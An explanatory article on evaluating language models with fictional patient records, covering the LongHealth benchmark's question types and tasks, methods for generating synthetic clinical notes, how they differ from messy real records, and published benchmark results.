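# Testing language models on fictional patient discharge notes: finding facts, negation and facts that change over time

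## Why models are tested on invented patients, and how the test is built

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's hospital notes and answer questions about them, such as which drugs the patient went home with, whether the patient ever had a brain scan, and which of two operations came first. To measure how often the answers are right, researchers ask models questions whose answers they already know. Some use de-identified records, which are real patients' records with names, dates and other identifying details removed or altered. Others use fictional records, which are clinical notes about invented patients. LongHealth uses fictional records, with 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 invented patients. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone can use to compare models. A hospital considering a model for its own patients will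 want to know what it can conclude from a high LongHealth score, and that depends first on what the test contains.

### The discharge summary

A discharge summary (or discharge note) is the document a hospital writes when a patient leaves. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, describe it as an account of the whole stay. Doctors record the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, and explain what caused what, why the team settled on a diagnosis and how the patient fared. They also add instructions for after discharge. The text usually has headings such as Chief Complaint (what brought the patient in), Major Surgical or Invasive Procedure, Brief Hospital Course (the story of the stay), Pertinent Results and Discharge Medications.

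Each admission produces a new summary, so a patient who is admitted repeatedly accumulates several. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, released 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, an average of a little over two each. The summaries come from MIMIC, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Kim and colleagues report that about 90% of the patients in the database have between one and five summaries.

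Even two or three discharge summaries can take a lot of work to read, because they are long, full of abbreviations, and written by different physicians in varying formats. Later summaries also don't simply replace earlier ones. An operation in the spring stays part of the patient's history permanently, while the drug list from the same admission may be out of date by the autumn. Facts that hold only for a period, such as the current drug or the latest potassium value, are called time-variant. A reader who takes one from the wrong summary gets a wrong answer, even if that summary is accurate.

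Clinicians go back to discharge summaries when a patient returns to hospital, during long-term care and while working out a diagnosis. Their questions tend to build on each other. Kim and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks which symptoms led to the admission, then what the evaluation of those symptoms revealed, then whether any of them brought on the next hospital stay. A model that could answer correctly would spare the doctor a search through every note. But models sometimes produce fluent answers with no basis in the text, and a doctor who hasn't read the notes would struggle to notice. For this reason Kim and colleagues also test models on evidence grounding, which means naming the passage that supports the answer.

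### Why researchers invent the patients

Privacy law is the first obstacle to testing models on real discharge summaries. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information that can identify a patient. A hospital can share notes for research once it has removed the kinds of identifier listed in the law's Safe Harbor provision. For MIMIC, Johnson and colleagues ran a rule-based program and a neural network over the notes and replaced everything that either of them flagged with three underscores. Earlier work had put the method's sensitivity at 99.9% on radiology reports, which means that it missed about one identifier in a thousand. A manual check of discharge summaries found no remaining identifiers. Johnson and colleagues say that the cost and complexity of removing identifiers are often the major barrier to sharing clinical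 text. Fictional records don't need this step because they describe no real patients.

De-identified notes still contain a lot of detail about a person's care, and PhysioNet, the MIT-based platform that distributes MIMIC, does not put them on the open web. A researcher must first apply to become a credentialed user and name a reference (the MIMIC team requires students and postdocs to name their supervisor). The researcher must also complete a training course in human subjects research, then sign a data use agreement for the specific database. Users agree not to try to identify anyone, not to share their access, and to use the data only for scientific research.

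Approval typically takes one to two weeks, according to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, but it may now take much longer. In a June 2026 entry in PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), the staff warned of significant delays after staffing changes in their group, and they had not withdrawn the warning there by 21 November. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced a block on some unnamed controlled-access datasets for users in countries including China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The block follows from a US Justice Department rule on bulk transfers of sensitive personal data.

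Researchers who have obtained the notes still need a model to process them, and the strongest models mostly run on their makers' servers. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) sets out the current rules. Users may not share the data with third parties, whether on an online platform or through an API (which lets a program send text to a company's model). PhysioNet strongly recommends running a model on the researcher's own machines, but it also sets conditions for people who use a cloud service anyway. The service must not retain the data, train on it or let its staff look at it, and researchers have to verify this themselves because PhysioNet says it can't.

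The ban and the conditions have been a little hard to reconcile for years. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out OpenAI's API and ChatGPT, but suggested using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service if the researcher opted out of human review.

Commercial models have been tested on MIMIC. Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions from MIMIC summaries and then tested 24 models, some of them proprietary. But each team must check that its run complies with the rules, even when it is repeating another team's work. Hospitals also set their own limits on notes that still identify the patient. Users of the ChatGPT service at Mount Sinai in New York agree not to send OpenAI any protected health information, while Columbia University's *Attestation Language* permits such information in AI tools from an approved list.

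Anna Sample is an invented LongHealth patient with a lymphoma, born on 1 January 1970. Because she isn't real, anyone may paste her notes into any model.

The difference is largest when the test is published. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), anyone who builds a dataset from MIMIC should treat it as sensitive and share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source. Readers therefore need the same credentials to see Kim and colleagues' questions as to see the notes. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) report in *Medmarks* that of the 37 benchmarks in MedHELM, an earlier medical suite, 16 are fully public, 7 require PhysioNet credentials and 14 are private, so outsiders cannot reproduce the full set of results. Their own suite uses only open datasets, including LongHealth but not the tests built on MIMIC.

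Other teams have used the same freedom for different purposes. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, ran LongHealth to find out whether extra training on medical text helps a model. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, used it to test a way of storing documents in less computer memory. They wanted a long text with hard questions and had no particular interest in medicine.

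Because the test is online, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and a contaminated model may answer correctly without finding the answer in the record. In 2024, Dorfner and colleagues chose recent benchmarks, including LongHealth, partly because the medical models in their comparison had probably not trained on them. That argument gets weaker the longer the questions stay online. A separate concern is that a made-up record may be tidier than a real one.

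### What LongHealth asks

Each of the 20 cases is between 5,090 and 6,754 words long, so the whole set has between about 100,000 and 135,000 words. A model's input is better measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Eyuboglu and colleagues put the notes of ten LongHealth patients at about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 per patient. Dorfner and colleagues had to leave out every model based on Llama 1 or Llama 2, Meta's models of 2023, because the notes did not fit. By 2025, as Eyuboglu and colleagues note, current models could take 100,000 to a million tokens of context, the text a model receives before it answers.

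The 400 questions average 20 per patient. Each has one right answer and four wrong options, called distractors. Five options are common in this field. *EHRNoteQA* (2024), a test built on MIMIC discharge summaries, uses the same format, and the model that wrote its options was instructed to fill every distractor with material from the patient's own summary. Such distractors are harder to dismiss because what they mention is in the record.

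LongHealth's questions fall into three categories, according to what they ask.

To answer an extraction question, the model has to find a fact stated in the record, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory value, and match it to one of the options.

A negation question is about something the doctors ruled out, the patient denied or nobody ever did. Eyuboglu and colleagues give this example: "Which of these examinations were never performed in Mrs. Sample?" The options are bone marrow aspiration, aspiration of cerebrospinal fluid, an MRI of the head, pulmonary function testing and cardiac stress testing. Her notes may not state the answer anywhere, but a reader can work it out by finding the examinations she did have and choosing the one that remains.

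A sorting question asks for the order of events. The printed example asks in which order John Williams, a patient with multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow), received several radiological examinations. Each of the five options lists scans in sequence, and most list seven. Two options agree on the first five scans and differ only in whether a PET-CT comes before or after the last whole-body CT. Someone who knew the general course of the illness but was unsure of one date could not choose between them.

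### What the model has to read

The category of a question is independent of the task, which is LongHealth's word for the situation in which the model has to answer. There are three tasks, which differ in what the context contains. Warner and colleagues describe them as follows:

In Task 1 the model reads the patient's own notes, which always contain the answer. The test asks each question five times, shuffling the documents so that the relevant passage is not always in the same place. The 400 questions therefore produce 2,000 answers per model. Shuffling probably matters most for sorting questions, because the model cannot infer the order of events from the order of the documents and has to use the dates.

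Task 2 mixes the patient's notes with notes about other patients. This makes the context longer and adds facts that could be mistaken for answers. For example, if another patient had a cardiac stress test, a model may wrongly attribute it to Mrs. Sample.

Task 3 leaves out the patient's notes and adds the option "Cannot be answered", which is always the correct choice. Choosing it is called abstention, and indicates that the documents given to the model do not contain the answer. The score is the share of questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstained would get full marks, so a Task 3 result means little without the same model's result on a task where the answer is present.

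The question about Mrs. Sample's examinations belongs to the negation category in all three tasks, but the right answer changes:

| Task | What the model reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs. Sample's notes, shuffled | The examination she never had |
| 2 | Mrs. Sample's notes among unrelated notes | The examination she never had |
| 3 | None of Mrs. Sample's notes | "Cannot be answered" |

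Negation and abstention are easy to confuse because both involve something missing. In Tasks 1 and 2, the model has the patient's record and can conclude that one examination never took place. In Task 3, it doesn't have her notes, so it has no grounds for any conclusion about her. If it concludes from the missing notes that she never had a head MRI, it makes a mistake that could cause harm on a ward.

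Some papers that report LongHealth results change these tasks. Eyuboglu and colleagues put the complete notes of ten patients into one context and asked about each patient in turn. This resembles Task 2, but they devised the ten-patient setup themselves, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Task 2 scores.

The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the model chose the right option. It doesn't measure how the model reached its answer or whether it could point to the supporting passage. Researchers still have to decide how the model should give its answer and how to grade it. Eyuboglu and colleagues told the model to think step by step and then repeat its chosen option word for word. Warner and colleagues found in early trials that models lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format, and that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for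 a concise answer. They wrote a grading program that accepts the letter, the exact text of the option or both, and is designed not to count "not C" as choosing C. It still marks an answer wrong if the model gives the wrong letter followed by the right text, and it can miss a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph.

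## How fictional records are written and how they differ from real ones

A tester needs an answer key to mark a model's answers. For a real record, someone has to work out the answers from the notes, and may get some wrong. A fictional record can come with its answers, because someone decided what happened to the patient before the notes were written. How far the tester can rely on those answers depends on whether clinicians wrote the notes, a language model wrote them from a list of facts, or a model rephrased real notes.

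### Notes written by clinicians

Clinicians know what a note looks like and what a colleague would leave out. For *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes* (Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues, 2024), a clinician wrote four notes from professional experience, without using any real patient's information. The clinician aimed for intermediate difficulty and did not try to make the notes easy for patients to read.

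The writer of a fictional note knows the right answers, but there may be no separate list of them. If the writer accidentally gives a scan one date in a March letter and another in a June summary, the tester will only find out by rereading. Writing the notes is also slow. Mannhardt and colleagues used only 12 notes, averaging 322 words, partly because it took a long time to write the fictional ones and to collect and de-identify the real ones.

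The other eight notes were real, donated by patients with a history of breast cancer. For each note, GPT-4 produced definitions of the medical terms, a version in simple English, a set of common questions with answers, a list of drugs and appointments, and a to-do list. Three clinicians checked the results and found 82 errors, 28 of which they considered potentially harmful. Only one error concerned any of the four fictional notes, while the real notes averaged about ten each. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

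The error rate is weak evidence of how current models perform. The sample was only twelve notes, and one of them accounted for many of the errors. Many of the errors were also minor. For example, GPT-4 defined "lower outer quadrant" as a part of the breast, although the term applies to other tissues too.

However, human readers also did worse on the real notes. In the same study, 200 people each read three notes, either all real or all fictional, and answered four multiple-choice questions per note about what the patient had to do next. Without help from GPT-4, they scored 0.45 out of 1 on the real notes and 0.62 on the fictional ones. Each note had its own questions, so differences in the questions may explain some of the gap. Mannhardt and colleagues think the fictional notes were probably less complex and less varied.

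With all of GPT-4's aids, the scores rose to 0.54 on the real notes and 0.67 on the fictional ones, but only the rise on the real notes was statistically significant. So easy notes can hide a model's errors, and they can also make a useful tool look useless because readers already do well without it.

### Notes generated from a list of facts

A tester who needs thousands of notes can create the facts first and then have a language model write the notes from them. Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester (2024) did this in *SimSUM* for 10,000 fictional visits to a family doctor by patients who might have a respiratory disease.

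They began with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of what makes what more likely, with probabilities attached. An expert chose 16 variables. They include conditions such as asthma and smoking, two diagnoses (pneumonia and the common cold), five symptoms, and whether the doctor prescribes antibiotics. The expert then estimated how strongly each cause produces each effect. A cold causes a cough with probability 0.7 and smoking with probability 0.6, and there is a 0.07 chance of a cough from some cause outside the network. The patient is free of a cough only if every one of these fails to produce it, so for a smoker with a cold:

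P(cough) = 1 − (1 − 0.07) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.89

A program went through the network from causes to effects and drew a value for each variable. It did this once for each of 10,000 patients and recorded each patient's facts as a row in a table.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a note for each patient. The prompt listed symptoms and underlying conditions but left out the diagnosis, which a doctor wouldn't yet know when taking notes. It also included details that fit the cause. For instance, a cough from asthma might be "dry", and one from pneumonia might have lasted over seven days.

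Real doctors don't write down every symptom a patient has or lacks, so the expert also estimated how often each one would come up. A doctor would mention shortness of breath in 95% of the patients who have it and 75% of those who don't. For pain, the figures were 75% and 30%. The program used these estimates to decide which symptoms GPT-4o should mention and which it should avoid. This is useful for testing negation because the tester knows both whether the patient had a symptom and whether the note was supposed to mention it. The table has the same entry for a patient who denied having pain and one whose doctor never brought it up, but a question about what the note says about pain has a different answer for each.

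Here the tester knows the right answers in advance, as long as the model writing the notes keeps to the facts it was given. Rabaey and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every note with its instructions. It flagged 52 of the 10,000 notes as inconsistent and rewrote them, but some differences from the original design remained. The expert had set the chance of mentioning nasal symptoms at 10% for patients without any, but a later count found them mentioned in 26.6% of those patients' notes. Part of the difference may come from the patients with no respiratory symptoms, about a third of the total, whose notes came from a different prompt. A tester should check the answer key against the finished notes as well as the table.

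Five family doctors rated 30 of the SimSUM notes from 1 to 5, giving averages of 4.92 for clinical accuracy, 4.53 for the realism of the patient's history and 4.15 for the realism of the physical examination. Several said the content was realistic but the format wasn't, because the notes used clean language and full sentences, and their own would be more complex. Rabaey and colleagues built SimSUM for research on methods of extracting information from text, and they strongly advise against using it to evaluate clinical models.

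Each SimSUM patient has a single visit, so the records can't be used to test questions about the order of events. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), a data science team at NHS England, released records for 70 fictional patients, with roughly 20 to 50 notes each, in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*. A population simulator supplies basic details such as age and gender, and the team picks the reason for admission from a list. GPT-4o then writes a "journey", a dated list of events such as ward rounds and operations. Another prompt checks whether the journey is realistic and can rewrite parts of it. GPT-4o then adds staff and details to each event and writes one note per event, and a further check compares each note with its event.

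The journey could serve as an answer key for questions about sorting events, since it has the date and time of each one. But it is only as reliable as the checks, which a model does, and no clinician has reviewed the released set. Poulett and colleagues warn that inaccurate timelines and inconsistencies between notes can still occur. The pipeline drops the discharge from the journey, so anyone who wants discharge summaries has to add that step.

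Clinicians who read early versions complained that the notes were too wordy, used unrealistic headings and abbreviations, and left out some types of document. They also noticed that the notes lacked statements that warning symptoms had been ruled out, which a negation test would need. The team fixed these problems but did not add complicated stays, such as one in which the first impression turns out to be wrong or the patient catches an infection in hospital. A test built on these records would therefore have few cases in which an early note and a late note disagree for good medical reasons.

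### Real notes in a model's words

Rephrasing starts from a real note, so the events and complications come from an actual hospital stay. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) rephrased 4.6 million notes from MIMIC with three small open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters). They asked for a paraphrase in high-quality English. Each model rephrased the notes twice, once whole and once in pieces of about 150 words.

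To measure how much information the rephrased notes kept, the team trained one set of prediction programs on the original notes and another on the rephrased ones. Both sets predicted deaths in hospital and readmissions within 30 days about equally well, so the rephrased notes kept the patient's general state. But they lost many details. Scores for assigning diagnosis codes, chosen from almost 8,000, fell by about 4 to 10 points out of 100 when the language models had rephrased whole notes, and by much less when they had rephrased the notes in pieces.

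Liu and colleagues then checked individual facts in 25 notes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split each original and each rephrased note into short statements, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled which statements the other version supported. Precision is the share of facts in the rephrased note that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's facts that remain after rephrasing.

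| Model | Notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All 25, rephrased whole | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Llama | Five long discharge summaries, whole | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Llama | The same five, in pieces | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mistral | All 25, rephrased whole | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | Five long discharge summaries, whole | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Mistral | The same five, in pieces | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Llama lost more than two thirds of the facts in the long summaries (over 2,000 words each). Splitting the summaries into pieces preserved far more facts but introduced more false statements, because the model sometimes guessed at context that was in another piece. Five summaries are too few for precise figures, and Liu and colleagues call this part exploratory. Larger models might well do better, but the team did not test any of the leading ones.

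One member of the team also sorted examples of the errors by type. The most common was misreading the clinical context. In one case, a model reported a blood pressure from the emergency department as the blood pressure at discharge. The models also confused times, such as by calling a current smoker a former smoker, and measurements, such as by reporting a blood pressure of 142 as a breathing rate of 142 per minute. They also made up facts, including a name for a patient whose real name had been removed.

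Errors like these make an answer key unreliable. Suppose a tester writes questions about the original note and then gives the model the rephrased one. If the rephrased note leaves out a head MRI, a question about which examination the patient never had has two right answers. The tester can avoid this by writing the questions from the rephrased note, but then has to work out the answers by reading it, as with any real record. Rephrasing also loses the privacy advantage of invented patients, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because each new note is a version of a real person's.

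### Textbook language and stereotyped patients

In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied the language of generated notes. They listed 12,960 fictional mental health patients, covering every combination of a set of ages, genders, sexualities, ethnicities, diagnoses, drugs, risks and treatment histories. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each wrote four documents per patient: an initial assessment, correspondence with the family doctor, a referral letter and a care plan. The team analysed the grammar of 192 of these texts, and a professor of mental health nursing on the team judged whether they would pass as clinical documents. The team did not compare the texts side by side with real notes, so the assessment of their realism relies on one expert's judgement.

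The structure and terminology were mostly right. Care plans consisted mainly of actions, and assessments had more descriptions, as they should. But the models had probably seen few real records in training and seemed to borrow from textbooks, research papers and court reports. Some referral letters explained what a common type of antidepressant is for, which a mental health team would already know. Such explanations are a problem for testing because they can give away an answer that a reader of real notes would have to know or infer.

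Llama's notes were also vague where real ones would be specific. One entry mentioned treatment with "antipsychotics" without naming a drug, and another mentioned laboratory tests without saying which ones or giving the results. A tester can't write an extraction question about a drug the note doesn't name. Doses varied for no clear reason and tended to be high. Some documents repeated the same passage two or three times, and some included a reminder that the report was fictional.

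Because the patients differed only in the listed characteristics, the team could also look for bias. Marijuana appeared 25 times in Llama's documents about White British patients and 1,189 times in those about Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients, so the rate per patient was about 24 times as high, though nothing in the patients' details justified a difference. In Mistral's documents, the rate was about one and a half times as high.

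Bias can also affect which patients a model invents. High blood pressure is about as common in women as in men, but a model asked to make up patients with it may produce almost nothing but men. It may also leave out some ethnic groups almost entirely. A test made from such records would reveal little about how a model handles the missing patients. The remedy is to stop the model from setting these characteristics. GPT-4o gave nearly every patient in the NHS England project a penicillin allergy until Poulett and colleagues began drawing allergies at random according to national rates. Rabaey and colleagues went further and told GPT-4o to leave out age and gender, because it kept producing the same ones.

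### What real records contain that tidy ones may lack

Much of the text in real hospital records is copied. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record, and found that 50.1% of all words were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, and a little under half of the duplicated text came from another author's note. The method misses paraphrases, so there is probably more repetition than it counts, although some of the matches may come from shared templates.

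Record length varied widely in the same data. The median was 4,285 words, slightly less than the shortest LongHealth case, but the mean was 16,826 and the longest record had 6.6 million.

Templates, which fill in parts of a note automatically, are another source of repetition. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that templates supplied 55.9% of the text in outpatient notes at an academic medical center in 2018. Doctors and other staff typed 29.4%, and the remaining 14.7% was copied.

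Copying does the most harm when the facts have changed. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) studied daily notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. The share of copied text in notes by resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied parts of 173 notes with drug charts, scan reports and orders, and found at least one error in 86% of them.

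Of the 521 errors, 320 were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan left out. Another 143 were statements that conflicted with what was done, and 58 were statements that had gone out of date. According to the copied text in one note, the team was stopping a heart drug because the patient was improving, but the patient had got worse and the drug had been restarted. Outdated statements were more common in notes with more copied text, though the correlation was weak (0.22). The other two types showed no such correlation. The reviewer checked only copied text, so the study doesn't show whether typed text would have been any better.

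Real notes also disagree with the rest of the record. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 105 notes from an older release of MIMIC with the hospital's tables of laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnoses and other data. The tables didn't support 2,195 of the 8,042 items checked (27%). For discharge summaries, they didn't support 1,456 of 3,497 (42%). Some of these items may still be true, because the tables could be wrong or incomplete. The figures also don't show how often two notes contradict each other, which is what matters in a test that uses only notes. Still, a fictional record with no disagreements is probably cleaner than a real one.

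In *Diagnosis decoded*, a study of German discharge summaries, abbreviations made up 14.5% of the words in the diagnosis sections, and 92.0% of those sections had at least one. The study cites rates of 8.9% to 20.1% for discharge summaries in Australia and the United States, though researchers differ on whether units and test names count as abbreviations. Some abbreviations have several meanings. For example, "CA" can stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or circa.

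Many abbreviations in real discharge letters are rare. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* audited 200 Australian letters and found 350 different abbreviations, 49% of which occurred only once. Neither a model nor the patient's next doctor can rely on having seen such abbreviations often.

Fictional records also differ from real ones in their typing errors and missing notes. Poulett and colleagues added typing errors after clinicians asked for more realism, but they gave each fictional staff member a random error rate instead of one measured in real notes. Real records can lack notes because the patient was treated at another hospital or because nobody wrote one, whereas the tester can make sure that every event in a fictional record has its document.

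### How a tester could add the mess

Leaving out outdated text copied from earlier notes is probably what most makes a fictional record unrealistically easy. If every statement was true on the day of its note, a model can find the current drug list by going to the latest note. In a real record, the latest note may contain a paragraph copied from the week before. A test without such paragraphs can't distinguish a model that works out which facts still hold from one that takes facts from the newest note. Contradictions between notes also matter, because if all the notes agree, a model only has to find one mention of a fact.

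A list of dated facts makes it easy to add copied text and contradictions to a fictional record. For example, if a drug is stopped on the third day, the tester can paste the second day's plan, which still includes the drug, into the fourth day's note. The right answer stays the same because the list hasn't changed. However, the record must also contain evidence that the drug was stopped, such as a drug chart or a dated entry. Without it, even a careful doctor couldn't answer the question, and the tester should either drop the question or accept "Cannot be answered" as correct.

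Missing notes could matter just as much for negation questions. A tester can delete a note, but must then recheck the answer key. If the deleted note was the only evidence of a scan, the patient still had the scan, but a reader can no longer tell from the record.

Abbreviations seem to matter less, although the evidence is limited. Rabaey and colleagues had GPT-4o write a compact version of every SimSUM note, with abbreviations and clipped sentences. They trained small programs to detect the five symptoms in each version, and scores were at most about two points out of 100 lower on the compact notes. But a model that invents abbreviations will tend to use ones that models already know, so a list from a particular hospital would make a harder test. Poulett and colleagues tried something similar by automatically replacing phrases using a clinician's list, but some abbreviations had meanings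 too complex for simple replacement, so they had a model insert them instead. Giving the model the clinician's list would be a reasonable compromise.

The same team varies the style by giving each fictional staff member a persona. One writes in bullet points, another in very short notes that only colleagues would understand, and each keeps the same style throughout the patient's stay. A program then adds typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing characters with ones from adjacent keys, dropping characters and doubling spaces. Current models can probably understand the text despite most of these errors, but a dropped character could turn 100 mg into 10 mg. The tester should either stop the program from altering numbers that questions depend on or keep a log of every change.

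It is best to keep the clean version and make one kind of change at a time. If a model scores 95% on the clean record and 80% on the same questions after the tester pastes in old paragraphs, the tester knows that the pasted paragraphs caused the drop.

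## Finding a stated fact in long and mixed records

The answer to an extraction question is stated outright in the record, so these should be the easiest of LongHealth's three kinds of question. Models still get some of them wrong, for reasons that depend on whether the record is long, contains many similar statements or includes other patients' notes.

### The steps in one extraction question

*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of a letter about Anna Sample, the invented lymphoma patient. The letter gives the stage of her disease, the findings of a head MRI and her drug treatment, which included polatuzumab vedotin at 1.8 mg per kilogram of body weight on day 1. A test question might be "What dose of polatuzumab vedotin did she receive?"

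The model first has to identify the patient. This is trivial in Task 1, where all the notes are Mrs. Sample's. In Task 2, the notes may include another lymphoma patient who had the same drug at a different dose, and a model that reports that patient's dose makes a wrong-patient error. Mrs. Sample's name is in the first sentence of her letter and the dose comes much further down, so the model has to connect the two.

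Next, the model has to find the passage. If it misses the passage, it may fall back on general medical knowledge. That would go unnoticed here, because 1.8 mg/kg is the usual dose of this drug.

The model must also distinguish the relevant passage from similar ones. A cancer record contains many doses, including those for other drugs in the same treatment and for the same drug in later cycles. A model that picks the wrong dose makes the kind of mix-up that Liu and colleagues found in rephrased notes.

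Finally, the model has to match what it found to one of the five options, which may use different words or units. A model that has correctly found 1.8 mg/kg can still choose "1.8 mg/m²", which is a matching error. The order of the options can also affect the score. Warner and colleagues ran several models repeatedly on M-ARC, a set of 100 medical exam questions. Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart when the order of the options changed between runs, and 2 points apart when it stayed the same.

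These steps describe what the question requires, but a language model doesn't necessarily go through them in order, and a wrong multiple-choice answer doesn't show which step failed. A different test in Warner and colleagues' suite, MedAgentBench v2, gives some idea of how models fail. The model has to look things up in a simulated hospital database by writing queries. The team took pairs of models and classified the tasks that only one of them solved. A large Qwen3 model failed 70 tasks that a smaller Qwen3 solved, and in 51 of them it had referred to the wrong patient. GPT-5.1 failed 37 tasks that the open model GLM 4.7 solved, 25 of them because it searched too narrowly or in the wrong category of data.

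So in both pairs, most of the failures came before the model had the right text. The proportions may be quite different in LongHealth, where the model doesn't have to write queries. The software also dropped the GPT models' earlier reasoning between steps, which may have made GPT-5.1 look worse than it is.

### LongHealth scores in Medmarks

The largest published set of LongHealth results comes from Medmarks, in which Warner and colleagues tested 61 models in 71 configurations, running some models at several levels of reasoning effort or numerical precision. The average LongHealth scores were 0.829 and 0.802. Only a test on British public health guidance had a higher average, 0.831. The average on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist exam questions with about ten options each, was 0.24.

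LongHealth doesn't label its two averages, but it discusses Task 1 before Task 2, so 0.829 is probably the score with the patient's own notes and 0.802 the score with unrelated notes mixed in. The difference equals about 11 of the 400 questions. Both averages also include negation and sorting questions, so neither measures only how well models find stated facts.

A model's size affects its score more than the task does. Models with over 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored about 0.87, while those with fewer than 7 billion scored between 0.57 and 0.70. The larger group consists of open models that fit on one server. Warner and colleagues put proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 in a separate class.

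The range for the smallest models may well be their averages on the two tasks, with 0.70 for Task 1 and 0.57 for Task 2. If so, unrelated notes cost them 13 points and cost the large models almost nothing. There were ten of these small models, and a loss of 13 points each would account for about two thirds of the gap between the overall averages:

(10 × 0.13) / 71 ≈ 0.018, out of a gap of 0.027

This is a guess about what the range means, but it would fit the idea that telling patients apart is mainly a problem for small models.

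Group averages also shift with the choice of models. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, an earlier release with 46 models, reported 0.88 for large models and 0.53 to 0.68 for the smallest. A difference of a point or two between such averages means little.

The strongest models in Medmarks, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, and nobody seems to have published LongHealth scores for their successors. Artificial Analysis has recent results on a harder test, *MLCR-AA*, which uses a benchmark from the company Wisedocs. Models must combine information from long, fragmented medical records like those insurance reviewers read. A response passes if it is complete and does not contradict the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%.

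The separate scores for accuracy and completeness help explain why the pass rate is so low. GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy, 98.9%, but isn't among the three most complete models, so it must have left something out in at least 39% of its responses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the most complete at 64.8%, but only 41.7% of its responses pass. Another 23% were complete but contained a contradiction. LongHealth questions can't show either problem very well, because each asks for one thing and includes the answer among the options. Someone reviewing a claim needs all the relevant facts and has no list to choose from.

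### What length and unrelated notes add

Longer records make extraction harder partly because of how models use their context. For each token it reads, a model stores a key, which is a list of numbers used for matching, and a value, which carries the content. To produce its next word, the model compares a query with every key and gives each token a weight. If s is the strength of the match, the weight of token j is

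weight of j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_N))

The weights add up to 1, so every extra token slightly lowers the weight of the relevant one. Suppose the token with Mrs. Sample's dose has a match score of 10 and every other token has 0. In a record of 12,000 tokens, roughly the length of one LongHealth patient's, the dose gets a weight of 0.65. With the records of about ten patients, or 120,000 tokens, its weight falls to 0.16.

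Real models repeat this calculation in many places at once, and they can learn to match more sharply. With a match of 15, the dose would keep a weight of 0.96 even among 120,000 tokens. But a sharper match on "dose of polatuzumab vedotin" does not help if another patient had the same drug, because that patient's dose matches equally well and gets the same weight. The model has to match on the patient too. Unrelated notes can therefore add competing matches as well as length, so a drop from Task 1 to Task 2 has two possible causes. A tester could separate them by adding the same amount of text with no medical facts in it.

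Length alone can worsen small models' performance. Zweiger and colleagues tested models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on LongHealth and found that performance declined beyond about 100,000 tokens. They attribute the decline to the models' limited ability to handle texts of that length.

Kaul, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records*, studied a different source of length, the medical codes that make up much of a real record in place of prose. These codes are long when written out. A heart attack becomes "ICD-10 I21: Acute myocardial infarction", and a typical code takes 8 to 20 tokens. They generated over 25,000 artificial patients with more than 14 million coded events, or about 560 per patient. Each question in their benchmark, PopMedQA, covers a group of 10 to 50 patients, and most questions are about 64,000, 128,000 or 256,000 tokens long.

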